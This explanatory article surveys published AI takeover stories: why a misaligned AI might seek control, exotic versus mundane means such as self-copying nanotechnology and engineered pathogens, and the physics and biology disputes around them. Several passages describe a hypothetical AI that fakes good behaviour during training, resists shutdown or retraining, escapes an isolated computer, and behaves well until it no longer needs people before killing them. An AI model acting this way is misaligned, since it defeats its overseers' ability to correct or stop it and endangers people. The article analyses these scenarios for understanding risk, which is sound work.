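# Exotic and mundane mechanisms in public stories of AI takeover

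## What a takeover story has to explain

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of humanity's future and people cannot win it back. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 of thinking machines that might "take control". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces the modern form of the worry to work in the 2000s and 2010s by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that governments commissioned, some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

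Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered the odds of catastrophe that AI researchers discuss among themselves: 10%, 20%, sometimes far more. A newcomer can't learn from a percentage how a catastrophe would happen. Takeover stories are meant to fill that gap with published accounts, in fiction or as scenarios, of how AI systems could take control from humanity.

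### The terms

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use the word in roughly this way. They distinguish misalignment from loss of control, since good enough safeguards might still keep a misaligned system in check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition, which includes goals that conflict with the intentions of users or of society. Neither definition implies malice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, because a badly specified objective can do the damage if the system has enough ability and access.

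A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. Storytellers often focus on the steps and leave the conditions unstated. In 2014 MIRI asked readers of the forum LessWrong for concrete routes to takeover, in a post titled *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. One commenter replied that a serious answer would have to begin with a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's energy and computing needs, and its motives, and that without those MIRI was asking for horror fiction.

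*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any human, or than humanity together, at nearly every mental task. *Human-level AI* is about as capable as a skilled person working at a computer. Because software is easy to copy, a company that owns one human-level AI could soon have a very large workforce of them. Holden Karnofsky built the main scenario of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) on this possibility.

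### Motive, means and aftermath

A complete takeover story has to explain why an AI would act against people, how it could win, and what would happen to people afterwards. The dispute over nanotechnology, pathogens and hacking is almost entirely about how it could win, and explaining the other two does little to settle it.

The usual explanation for why an AI would seek control is that control is useful for nearly any goal. A system with a goal its makers did not intend can pursue it more effectively with more money and computing power, and cannot pursue it if someone switches it off or retrains it, so it has a reason to gather resources and resist correction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a smart enough misaligned AI could fake good behaviour during training and wait to act until it had copied itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Whether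 real systems have such tendencies is an empirical question. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of deception, self-preservation and similar properties, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The phrase describes the quality of the studies, not the probability of loss of control, and the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

An author can assume an AI's motive for takeover and argue only about the means. Karnofsky, for example, asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and then asks only whether the attempt would succeed. A reviewer for Lawfare similarly listed the difficulty of alignment and the success of a misaligned AI as separate open questions in 2025. Because the questions are separate, finding the means absurd or convincing is not evidence about whether an AI would attempt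 a takeover. Some researchers don't discuss means at all. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that discussion of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence tends to centre on preventing or aligning such a system, and that people write fewer concrete scenarios.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three end states after a takeover: extinction; a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers; and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but cannot regain a say over the long run. They insist that extinction needs its own argument, because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and even an unprecedented disaster would leave some of them able to adapt. An AI would not have to be hostile to cause extinction. *But why would the AI kill us?* tries to explain why an AI that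 was merely indifferent to people would still destroy them.

The ending also changes what counts as success for the AI. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that if everyone on Earth died tomorrow, the AI responsible would probably doom itself too. People run the power stations and the chip factories. A story that ends in extinction, unlike one that ends in disempowerment, therefore has to explain who keeps the electricity on.

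### Four scales of exoticness

An *exotic mechanism* is a means of takeover that depends on technology nobody has built or abilities nobody has seen. The standard example is *molecular nanotechnology*, proposed machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. A *mundane mechanism* uses things already known to work, such as hacking, money, recruited people, ordinary weapons or economic dependence. Most stories fall somewhere between the two, and they vary on at least four scales. To illustrate these scales, suppose an AI system that schedules cargo for a port operator ends up deciding which countries receive food and fuel, and governments obey it.

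A takeover story has to explain how capable the AI is. In the mundane version, the AI plans and bargains about as well as a good logistics manager, and the operator runs half a million copies of it. In the exotic version, a single system outthinks all the shipping lines and ministries combined and foresees each countermove.

A story can pair any of these AIs with old or new technology. With old technology, the AI steals passwords, bribes customs officers and sends orders to cranes that already run on software. With new technology, it designs machines that copy themselves and assemble a rival fleet out of seawater and rock. *For FAI*, a LessWrong post of June 2013 (the letters stand for "friendly AI"), describes an exotic AI that uses mundane technology. Its author, who works on materials, doubts that anyone could build self-copying machines of this kind, but is "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human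 AI could take over by manipulating people and rigging elections.

A takeover story also has to explain how quickly the AI takes over. The cargo AI might win the ports one contract at a time over fifteen years, or it might lock the gates of every port on Earth within the same minute. The fast extreme is Yudkowsky's scenario, quoted by AI Impacts, in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Analysts often sort scenarios by speed. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) divides seven published scenarios into fast and slow, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* separates rapid from gradual progress in its scenarios for policymakers.

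The fourth scale measures how much people unwittingly help. At the exotic end they give no help. The operator distrusts the system and keeps it on an isolated computer, so the AI has to escape and then take each port against resistance. At the mundane end the ports hand over scheduling, then customs, then security, because a port that refuses loses business to one that agrees. By the time the AI stops following instructions, nobody remembers how to run a harbour by hand. Uuk and colleagues, following an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, define *passive* loss of control as people delegating decisions until oversight becomes impractical. In *active* loss of control, the AI itself works to get around oversight. The cargo plot could begin as passive loss of control and become active in its last chapter.

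An author cannot set the four scales independently. An author who takes away the AI's fifteen years and its trusting customers must give it more ability or better technology for the plot to work. If the AI stays ordinary, the author has to explain why people went on trusting it for so long. A mundane mechanism can also be implausible. One respondent to MIRI's request suggested an AI that gains its resources lawfully by running a very successful company, and another asked how the company would avoid anti-monopoly laws. Many readers know enough about business to raise that kind of objection, but very few know enough about self-copying machines to question a story that uses them.

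### Forecast, illustration and lower bound

How much an objection damages a story depends on what the author offered the story as. A *forecast* is a claim about what will probably happen. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, was meant as a forecast in something like this sense. Its summary, which a user named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the scenario their "best guess". A critic may fairly attack a forecast at any unlikely step, and long forecasts are easy to attack because the probabilities of their steps multiply. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

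An *illustration* is one of many possible examples. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tell an extinction story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but in its online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story "isn't a prediction" and warn against fixing on any one narrative. The 11% figure doesn't count against them, since they never claimed that this particular plot would come true. Other people can even replace parts of an illustration. 80,000 Hours changed several details in its video retelling, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, and published a list of the changes. To undermine an illustration, a critic has to show that the alternatives share its defect, as they do when every example an author can think of needs the same impossible machine.

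The *lower-bound argument* is that if one route to takeover is possible, a more capable mind would find a route at least as good. More exactly, let V(c) be the chance that the best plan available to an AI of capability c succeeds. A stronger mind in the same position can plan anything a weaker one can, so V never falls as c rises. If the route in the story would work with probability p for a mind of capability c, then V(c′) ≥ p for every c′ above c. In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky offers his nanotechnology route as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

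A lower-bound argument already allows for the possibility that a real AI would probably choose some other method, so that objection doesn't refute it. Two other objections do count against it. The first is that the route is physically impossible, in which case p is zero and the argument gives no useful lower bound. The second is that the real AI would lack something the imagined one had, such as an internet connection or a gullible helper. The inequality compares minds in the same position, so it doesn't rule out a brilliant system with no access having worse options than a mediocre one with plenty.

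Much of the later dispute comes from mistaking one of these for another. *For FAI* treats nanotechnology as an extra detail that makes the whole story less probable than AI alone, which is the right way to judge a forecast. A commenter under the post had always taken Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would use some powerful technology, with nanotechnology as one of a dozen candidates, so the chance of at least one working was "pretty high". Both are right about probability, since adding a required step lowers the odds and adding an alternative route raises them. They disagree about which of these Yudkowsky had done.

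A disclaimer does not reliably prevent the confusion. In Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (2026), a writer who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios complains that readers misunderstand such writing even when the author is "completely upfront" about it. The article describes speculative fiction writers as starting from the ending and working backwards, including only the steps that lead there. That method would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but it is harmless in a lower-bound argument as long as each step is possible.

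### Timeline

- **2008:** Yudkowsky publishes a route to takeover that runs through mail-order DNA to nanotechnology.
- **2013:** The author of *For FAI* complains that such stories harm the credibility of AI researchers.
- **2014:** MIRI, in its *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, asks for routes with little advanced nanotechnology.
- **2019:** Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* describes people losing control to widely used AI systems by degrees.
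- **2021:** Clarke and Martin compare seven scenarios, most of them slow.
- **2022:** Karnofsky argues that human-level AI could defeat humanity; Yudkowsky restates the nanotechnology route in *AGI Ruin*.
- **April 2025:** Kokotajlo and colleagues publish AI 2027.
- **September 2025:** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **2026:** Europe 2031, a scenario by eight AI researchers, think-tankers and investors, goes viral, to the dismay of Gizmodo.

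## Takeover by nanotechnology: the story and the dispute over its physics

The nanotechnology in takeover stories comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described *assemblers*, machines too small to see that would build objects by guiding molecules into place. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything visible, so assemblers would first build more assemblers. *Nanotechnology and the Gray Goo Scenario* (Fries, 2018) quotes Drexler's arithmetic. If each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, one machine becomes about 68 billion (2³⁶) in ten hours. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw material long before.

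Assemblers that could feed on living things would have far more raw material. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the grey goo problem. The passage in the book is only two pages long, and Drexler used it to argue for precautions.

Drexler's second major book, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT and is mostly about factories. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* compares the proposed *nanofactory* to a 3D printer. The factory would take in simple molecules and assemble them according to a data file, with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. It would work by *mechanosynthesis*, which forms chemical bonds by pushing molecules together at a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules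 drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide.

### How grey goo became an embarrassment

By 2000 the word "nanotechnology" had a second, tamer meaning. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme that President Clinton launched, applied it to any work on matter between 1 and 100 nanometres, including computer chips, coatings and drug carriers. The people who made these products now worked in "nanotechnology", a word also associated with grey goo.

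The association soon became awkward. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned about self-copying machines in *Wired* in April 2000. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of them escape from a laboratory in Nevada, spent 15 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. A few months later the ETC Group, a Canadian watchdog organisation, listed grey goo among the field's hazards and called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The moratorium would have stopped the sale of ordinary particles and coatings unrelated to assemblers.

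Fries describes how business and scientific circles responded by distancing themselves from Drexler. An industry lobby, the NanoBusiness Alliance, got molecular manufacturing excluded from funding under a 2003 US research act, and its spokesman dismissed Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, also had close ties to people who pay to have their bodies frozen after death, and MIT Technology Review reported that such associations had damaged the institute's reputation among mainstream researchers.

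In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that nanofactories would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines. This did little for Drexler's reputation. Fries, drawing on the scholar Colin Milburn, sees Drexler as a scapegoat. In this account, once scientists had exposed grey goo as fiction, they could dismiss more ordinary worries about nanoparticles along with it. If that is right, the ridicule owed a good deal to money and public relations and is weak evidence about the physics.

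Drexler and Phoenix also did not rule out roaming replicators in 2004. They said only that a manufacturer would not need them. An AI trying to spread without permission would want replicators that could roam.

### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Drexler's best-known scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 Smalley published two objections to assemblers. The "fat fingers" objection is that a machine controlling a reaction would have to hold every atom involved, and its fingers, also made of atoms, would not fit into the space. The "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom bonded to a finger would not come off. The Foresight Institute quotes Smalley as saying that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers".

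Drexler and Smalley debated the question in four letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters. Drexler replied that none of his designs had fingers, and that enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells don't have them either. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms do not need to be held because they are already bonded to their neighbours.

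Smalley accepted the comparison but replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or anything else that water would spoil. A machine that worked dry, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that he meant the dry version. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together, and the arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. In his last letter, Smalley conceded that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but insisted that the result would usually be the wrong reaction. He wrote that the list of reactions that worked reliably in this way would be "a very, very short list", and ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

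The Foresight Institute treated the remark about enzymes as a concession. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that the two men had talked past each other and settled nothing, though it added that nobody had yet sustained a scientific case against Drexler. The underlying question was how often the intended bond forms when someone pushes two molecules together in the right place. An experiment could answer this, but both men argued from theory, and good measurements for carbon came only in 2026.

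### Yudkowsky's route

By the time Yudkowsky (2008) wrote about AI and nanotechnology for a general academic audience, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press), the subject already had a bad name. In his scenario, a superintelligent AI works out how proteins fold and designs some that will assemble themselves into a simple machine. It orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories and finds someone who will combine them without knowing who the customer is. The result is a crude molecular factory that accepts instructions. The AI uses it to build a better one, and continues until it has the kind of technology that Drexler described.

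Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take a week from the moment the AI solved protein folding. His estimate was so short for an engineering project of this size because he assumed an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, and so could do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He added that with that much time to think, he would perhaps find a better plan himself.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky continued the story to its end. The factory makes "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air. They spread on the wind, enter people's bodies and wait. Then everyone dies at once, so there is no war and nobody has time to respond.

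Yudkowsky used this plot to support the more general claim that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable channel to the outside world could gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. Nanotechnology was his example, and he offered it as a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

The nanotechnology story works as a lower bound only if three things are true. The machines must be physically possible. An AI must be able to design them with few experiments, or with experiments that nobody notices. The whole process must also finish before people or other AI systems stop it. Most of the published argument is about the first condition, which is the easiest to defend and does not establish the other two.

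Critics used to object that even a superintelligence would need impossibly large computers to predict how a protein folds. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes from their sequences, showed this was wrong, and Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin* that the objection became rarer afterward. Still, predicting the shape of one protein is a much smaller task than designing a set of proteins that assemble into a working factory.

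### The argument from biology

Yudkowsky and Soares make the physical case for nanotechnology at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's takeover plot doesn't use nanotechnology, and they write that their guess about it "isn't critical" to their argument.

The case for Drexler's proposal begins with living things. Algae are solar-powered, self-copying microscopic factories, a few thousandths of a millimetre across, that can double in number in less than a day. Each alga contains ribosomes, which are themselves factories that read genetic messages and assemble the proteins those messages specify. Proteins can in turn make other materials, such as the mineral in bone. So the basic abilities in the proposal already exist in nature.

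The second step of the argument is that engineers could do much better than nature. A protein folds into shape mostly under forces that Yudkowsky and Soares compare to static cling. These forces are tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They think evolution produced such weak material because it is easy to modify. A loosely folded protein often still works after a small mutation, while a small change to a rigid, tightly bonded structure usually makes it useless.

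Evolution also cannot make several changes at once if each is useless alone. Suppose a new organ needs five genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one. Only one individual in 100,000 (0.1⁵) would have all five, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. An engineer can draw the finished design. By this reasoning, evolution should have missed many good machines. Freely rotating wheels are an example. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, such wheels evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules.

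Their showpiece is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, designed on paper in 1998. It is a pressure tank one thousandth of a millimetre across, with walls of diamond or sapphire-like crystal. Freitas calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and proposed filling it to only 1,000. At that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the body's tissues as the same volume of natural red cells. A person with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours.

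Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this exact design might well fail, and that no one knows how to build it. They use it to show how far biology is from the physical limits. For the takeover story, they cite *Nanosystems*, in which Drexler conservatively estimates that replicators could double every hour. They also cite a later paper in which Freitas calculated that replicators living on air and sunlight could black out the sky in less than three days.

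The examples are sound individually, but they show different things, since algae copy themselves but are soft, and the diamond tank is strong but cannot copy itself. A replicator that lives outdoors and cuts through cells like a lawnmower through grass, to paraphrase the supplement, would have to be strong and also copy itself, and the critics' best arguments are about whether one machine could do both. Enzymes work by changing shape to grip a molecule, alter it and release it, which they can do because some of the forces involved are weak. In a structure with only strong bonds, every grip is hard to undo. There is also no known way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures, so it isn't clear how a machine with a diamond shell would open up to divide.

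Critics also dislike the phrase "static cling". A protein's backbone is a chain joined by strong covalent bonds, the same type that holds diamond together. That is why many proteins that lose their shape when heated fold up again as they cool. The supplement acknowledges the strong backbone in a footnote. Yudkowsky argues that the comparison holds where it matters to the story, since weak forces do hold a cell's outer membrane together and a stiff machine could tear it.

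The growth rates are also somewhat doubtful. Algae can double daily and have existed for a very long time without covering the planet, often because they run short of iron. A machine built only from elements in the air would escape that limit, but it would lack the metals that many enzymes need.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a way to get from soft machines to hard ones. Ribosomes would make proteins, the proteins would handle tougher materials, and each generation of tools would build a stiffer one. Nobody has built the first tool in the series or shown that the process is impossible.

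### What laboratories have managed to build

In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale found that the earliest use of "diamondoid bacteria" was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021, and that the phrase did not appear in the scientific literature. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while advocates of nanofactories use it more loosely for almost any stiff, strongly bonded material. A reader who searched for the full phrase would find only Yudkowsky and people quoting him, and might reasonably conclude that he had made the science up. Yudkowsky later said that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria. The physicist replied that this was worse, because all bacteria are covalently bonded.

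There was real research behind the idea, however. In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to have working mechanosynthesis and mass assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its publications were all theory and simulation. One of them studied the simplest useful operation, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. The tool placed the pair easily but had trouble letting go, much as Smalley had said. In four out of five simulated attempts with the better tool, the carbon came away with it. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time.

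The only experimental group to join the project was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had initially criticized Drexler's ideas. After ten months, the group had a few blurry images of a diamond surface but had not achieved mechanosynthesis. Moriarty said the main difficulty was the probe. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged probe by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the probe's tip lost its shape, the group had to move it to a piece of metal, restore it there and move it back. The group gave up on diamond and had more success with silicon.

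The investigator concluded in 2023 that the field was nearly dead, that nobody had placed even one pair of carbon atoms as planned, and that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they were possible at all. Moriarty pointed out that no one had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

Part of that verdict is now out of date. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa.

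A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a flat surface, but the team's moves a flat silicon chip over a surface scattered with tall molecules, each of which serves as both needle and tool. Each molecule carries two carbon atoms at its tip, protected by an iodine atom. The team removes the iodine with a voltage, lines the molecule up with the target and switches the voltage off. They then bring the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip back, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and both carbon atoms stay on the chip.

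This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Cowie and colleagues then arranged nine pairs in an X, and placed one pair on top of another to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Building on top of an earlier piece is a small first step towards the three-dimensional assembly that Moriarty had found missing.

The results also bear on the 2003 argument. Smalley had asked whether Drexler seriously believed in precise chemistry "with only dry surfaces and a vacuum". The Ottawa team achieved it under those conditions, without fingers. But the results also give some support to Smalley's other point, that pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. The 93% rate depended on preparing the site so that hydrogen covered the silicon everywhere except the two spots where the carbon should attach. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports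 that on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54%, and often tore a silicon atom out of the surface instead.

Removing silicon is sometimes useful, so Blue and colleagues designed a tool to do only that. They replaced one germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond inside the tool, and they also shortened its legs. The tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and could also pick up stray atoms left by earlier steps. The list of reliable reactions is still short, but chemists can add to it by designing new tools.

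Experiments are still very far from producing a nanofactory. *Nanosystems* includes a design for a gear of about 3,500 atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take 1,750 steps, and if any failure ruined the part, the builder would need a failure rate of about one in 2,500 to have an even chance of finishing. The Ottawa team's failure rate for placing carbon was about one in 15. Correcting errors along the way would allow a higher failure rate but add steps. The carbon experiments took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, in a near-perfect vacuum, with a microscope vastly larger than anything it built. A replicator in the open air would have to find its own raw material, power itself, work while heat shook all its parts, and make a complete copy of itself. No laboratory has done any of this with stiff, non-biological machinery.

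### Could thinking replace experiments?

Defenders of the route can accept all of this and still argue that slow progress by a few dozen people does not tell us what a superintelligence could do. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* makes a related argument about physics. It argues that there are so many possible designs that an objection to any particular one can probably be worked around, and that a real proof of impossibility would have to show that existing life is close to optimal in every way that matters.

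The two sides are closer on the physics than they appear. In the discussion that followed the 2023 investigation, the physicist gave diamond-like nanofactories at most a 10% chance, but was more than 95% confident that *some* self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible. A defender of the route agreed with the second figure. The defender gave only about a 5% chance to diamond-like machines in particular, and about 50% to a million superintelligences producing something comparable within a few years. The two disagreed about how fast such machines could be developed.

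How quickly an AI could develop nanotechnology depends on how much of the work is experiment. If the guess of 60 years is right for human researchers, and a tenth of that time goes on experiments that cannot be hurried, then even an infinitely fast thinker would need six years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the experimental part to be short because they see this kind of engineering as mostly a matter of thought. A better thinker would presumably choose better experiments and run many at once. The physicist expected experiments to be the bottleneck, since an AI would have to rely on people working at human speed or get someone to build it an automated laboratory, which would itself be slow and conspicuous.

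The 2026 results partly support each side. When the first tool was used on bare silicon, either of two bonds could break. Their calculated strengths were 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, and Blue and colleagues say that this difference of less than 1% made the outcome hard to predict. They had to run the experiment and count the outcomes. But when they redesigned the tool, they used theory to choose which atom to change, and the new design worked. A superintelligence would have better theory than they did, but it would also have to answer many more questions than which of two bonds breaks first.

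Another participant in these debates suggested imagining a team of human scientists with a billion years to think, but with no more computing power than the AI would have and practically no experiments. The participant put the chance that the team could then build nanotechnology quickly at perhaps 40%. This figure is a guess, like the others here, and the question remains open because hardly anyone has relevant experience of what a billion years of thought can replace.

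This uncertainty matters most at the first stage of Yudkowsky's route. *For FAI*, written by a materials specialist, compares building molecular nanotechnology to making Lego models by shaking the box while blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares use almost the same image for ordinary chemistry, and they present mechanosynthesis as the alternative, in which the builder can place each brick by hand. That is a fair reply for the later stages, but at the start the AI has no way to place molecules individually. Its first factory has to assemble itself in a container of mixed proteins, and if the design is slightly wrong, the AI must learn this from a stranger who doesn't know what the mixture was for.

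### Dependence on human industry

Even with a perfect weapon, the AI would face the problem that AI Impacts raised: it would still need people to keep its power and hardware going. To survive without them, it would first have to replace an industrial chain that runs from mines to chip factories, without alarming anyone. Critics add that the AI is weakest in this area. It may be unbeatable at anything done on a computer, but it starts with no hands or land in a world of billions of potentially hostile people. If the replacement takes years, other AI systems will appear before it is finished, and some of them may aim to keep people alive.

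Nanotechnology is in Yudkowsky's plot largely to answer this objection. The replicators serve as both a weapon and the new industry. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, they can join into larger structures, including power plants, so an AI that had them would no longer need the electricity grid.

Critics reply that this makes the plot even more demanding. A machine the size of a bacterium can hold very little computing power, so something else has to direct the first factory. The person who mixed the ingredients would apparently also have to connect the result to the AI. One answer is that the replicators could build computers for the AI to run on, but then the early, fragile stage has to produce computers as well as copies of itself before anyone notices.

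The other answer is a slower takeover, in which the AI works with people while it needs them. It can earn money, be useful, and offer designs for robots and automated factories that its customers are glad to build. At each stage it would check whether it could manage without people, and it would behave well until it could. This takes years and needs no new physics. It also needs no replicators, because by the end the AI has an ordinary industry of its own.

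In the story, nanotechnology both kills people and keeps the AI running afterwards. The killing is easier to explain by other means. A writer who wants a more believable weapon than diamondoid bacteria can choose a real one, such as an engineered virus, which needs no mechanosynthesis. But a virus can't run a power station, so the writer still has to explain what keeps the AI running.

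## Engineered pathogens: from science fiction to official concern

An *engineered pathogen* is a disease agent that someone has deliberately altered or designed to do more harm than natural ones. Writers can defend this mechanism more easily than nanotechnology because it requires no new physics, and viruses and bacteria already copy themselves, spread between people and kill. Both AI 2027 and the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* use engineered pathogens.

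Nearly every reader has also lived through a pandemic since 2020. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, points out that Covid-19 was far milder than the plagues of fiction but still gave people some idea of how society would react. Such fiction had reached officials long before Covid-19. Liptak retells how President Clinton, disturbed by Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, asked the deputy secretary of defence in the Oval Office whether a terrorist could do what the novel described. Preston's acknowledgments listed more than a hundred experts, including members of Clinton's administration.

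The latest book of this kind is *Biological War: A Scenario* (2026) by the journalist Annie Jacobsen. An engineered disease escapes from a Russian laboratory after an accident, and American society collapses within days. The Week's *Book reviews* called the scenario "terrifyingly plausible" but wrongly said that pathogens quickly wipe out humanity in it. Liptak reports that the book ends with survivors living in something like feudal strongholds. Much of the argument about pathogens makes the same mistake of treating a collapse as an extinction.

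James Phillips, a former British government adviser, reviewed the book in *Will any lone fanatic soon be capable of bioterrorism?* (The Spectator, 2026). He expected specialists to object to the speed of the collapse and even to the plausibility of the pathogen, but wrote "let them quibble" because he considered the scenario "a floor, not a ceiling". Yudkowsky makes a similar lower-bound argument for nanotechnology.

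### The meeting in Downing Street

Phillips had heard experts dismiss the idea six years earlier. In the summer of 2020, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, held a meeting on pandemics in Downing Street at Phillips's urging. Cummings worried that a small group, or even one person, might cheaply obtain or build an engineered pathogen. The scientists and security officials there told him "You can't beat Darwin" and said the idea was essentially science fiction.

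Phillips doesn't explain the reasoning behind that slogan, but it resembles a common argument about trade-offs. A disease that quickly kills or incapacitates people has less time to spread, because they meet few others. Evolution has produced an enormous number of pathogen variants, so if one disease could easily be both extremely contagious and nearly always fatal to humans, it would probably have appeared by now.

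The usual reply is that evolution favours pathogens that leave many descendants, and killing the host is often a poor way to do that. The absence of such a disease from nature is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could make it. Yudkowsky and Soares reason in the same way about machines that never evolved. This reasoning answers one argument that such diseases and machines are impossible, but it doesn't show that they are possible.

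Phillips told Cummings that laboratories had already done much of what the experts had just declared impossible. He had seen some of it himself five years earlier, scientists published such work openly, and President Obama had paused funding for some research of this kind in 2014. These examples are good evidence against the claim that nobody can improve on nature, but weaker evidence on Cummings's question about a small group working cheaply, because they came from professional laboratories. Phillips himself writes in 2026 that a lone amateur still lacks the necessary skill and resources, although he thinks this margin of safety is shrinking. The experts in 2020 were therefore closer to the truth on Cummings's question than the anecdote suggests, though they were wrong to treat a temporary difficulty as permanent.

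### Counting the survivors

Another objection is that a terrible disease, though possible, might not kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes how he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, investigated whether AI could cause human extinction. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would try, and examined nuclear war, disease and climate change as means.

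A disease that killed 99.99% of the people on Earth would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To prevent that, a disease would have to leave fewer than about one person in two million alive. It would also have to reach everyone, including communities that isolated themselves as soon as they heard about it.

Even so, the team judged disease a plausible extinction threat, a conclusion it did not reach about nuclear weapons. Vermeer thinks that near-total lethality is probably achievable and that the isolated communities are the main obstacle. An AI would have to hunt them down after society had collapsed, so Vermeer says it would need to be able to operate without people. Vermeer lists three other requirements: the goal of extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, and enough persuasive skill to get human help while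 hiding its purpose.

An AI trying to take control can leave survivors, as long as they are too few or too disorganised to resist. It still needs electricity, and AI 2027 deals with that by giving its AI a robot economy before the disease is released. This makes the disease a more believable weapon, but it also means the AI has largely won before using it.

### Where the high estimates come from

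In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He put the chance for natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000.

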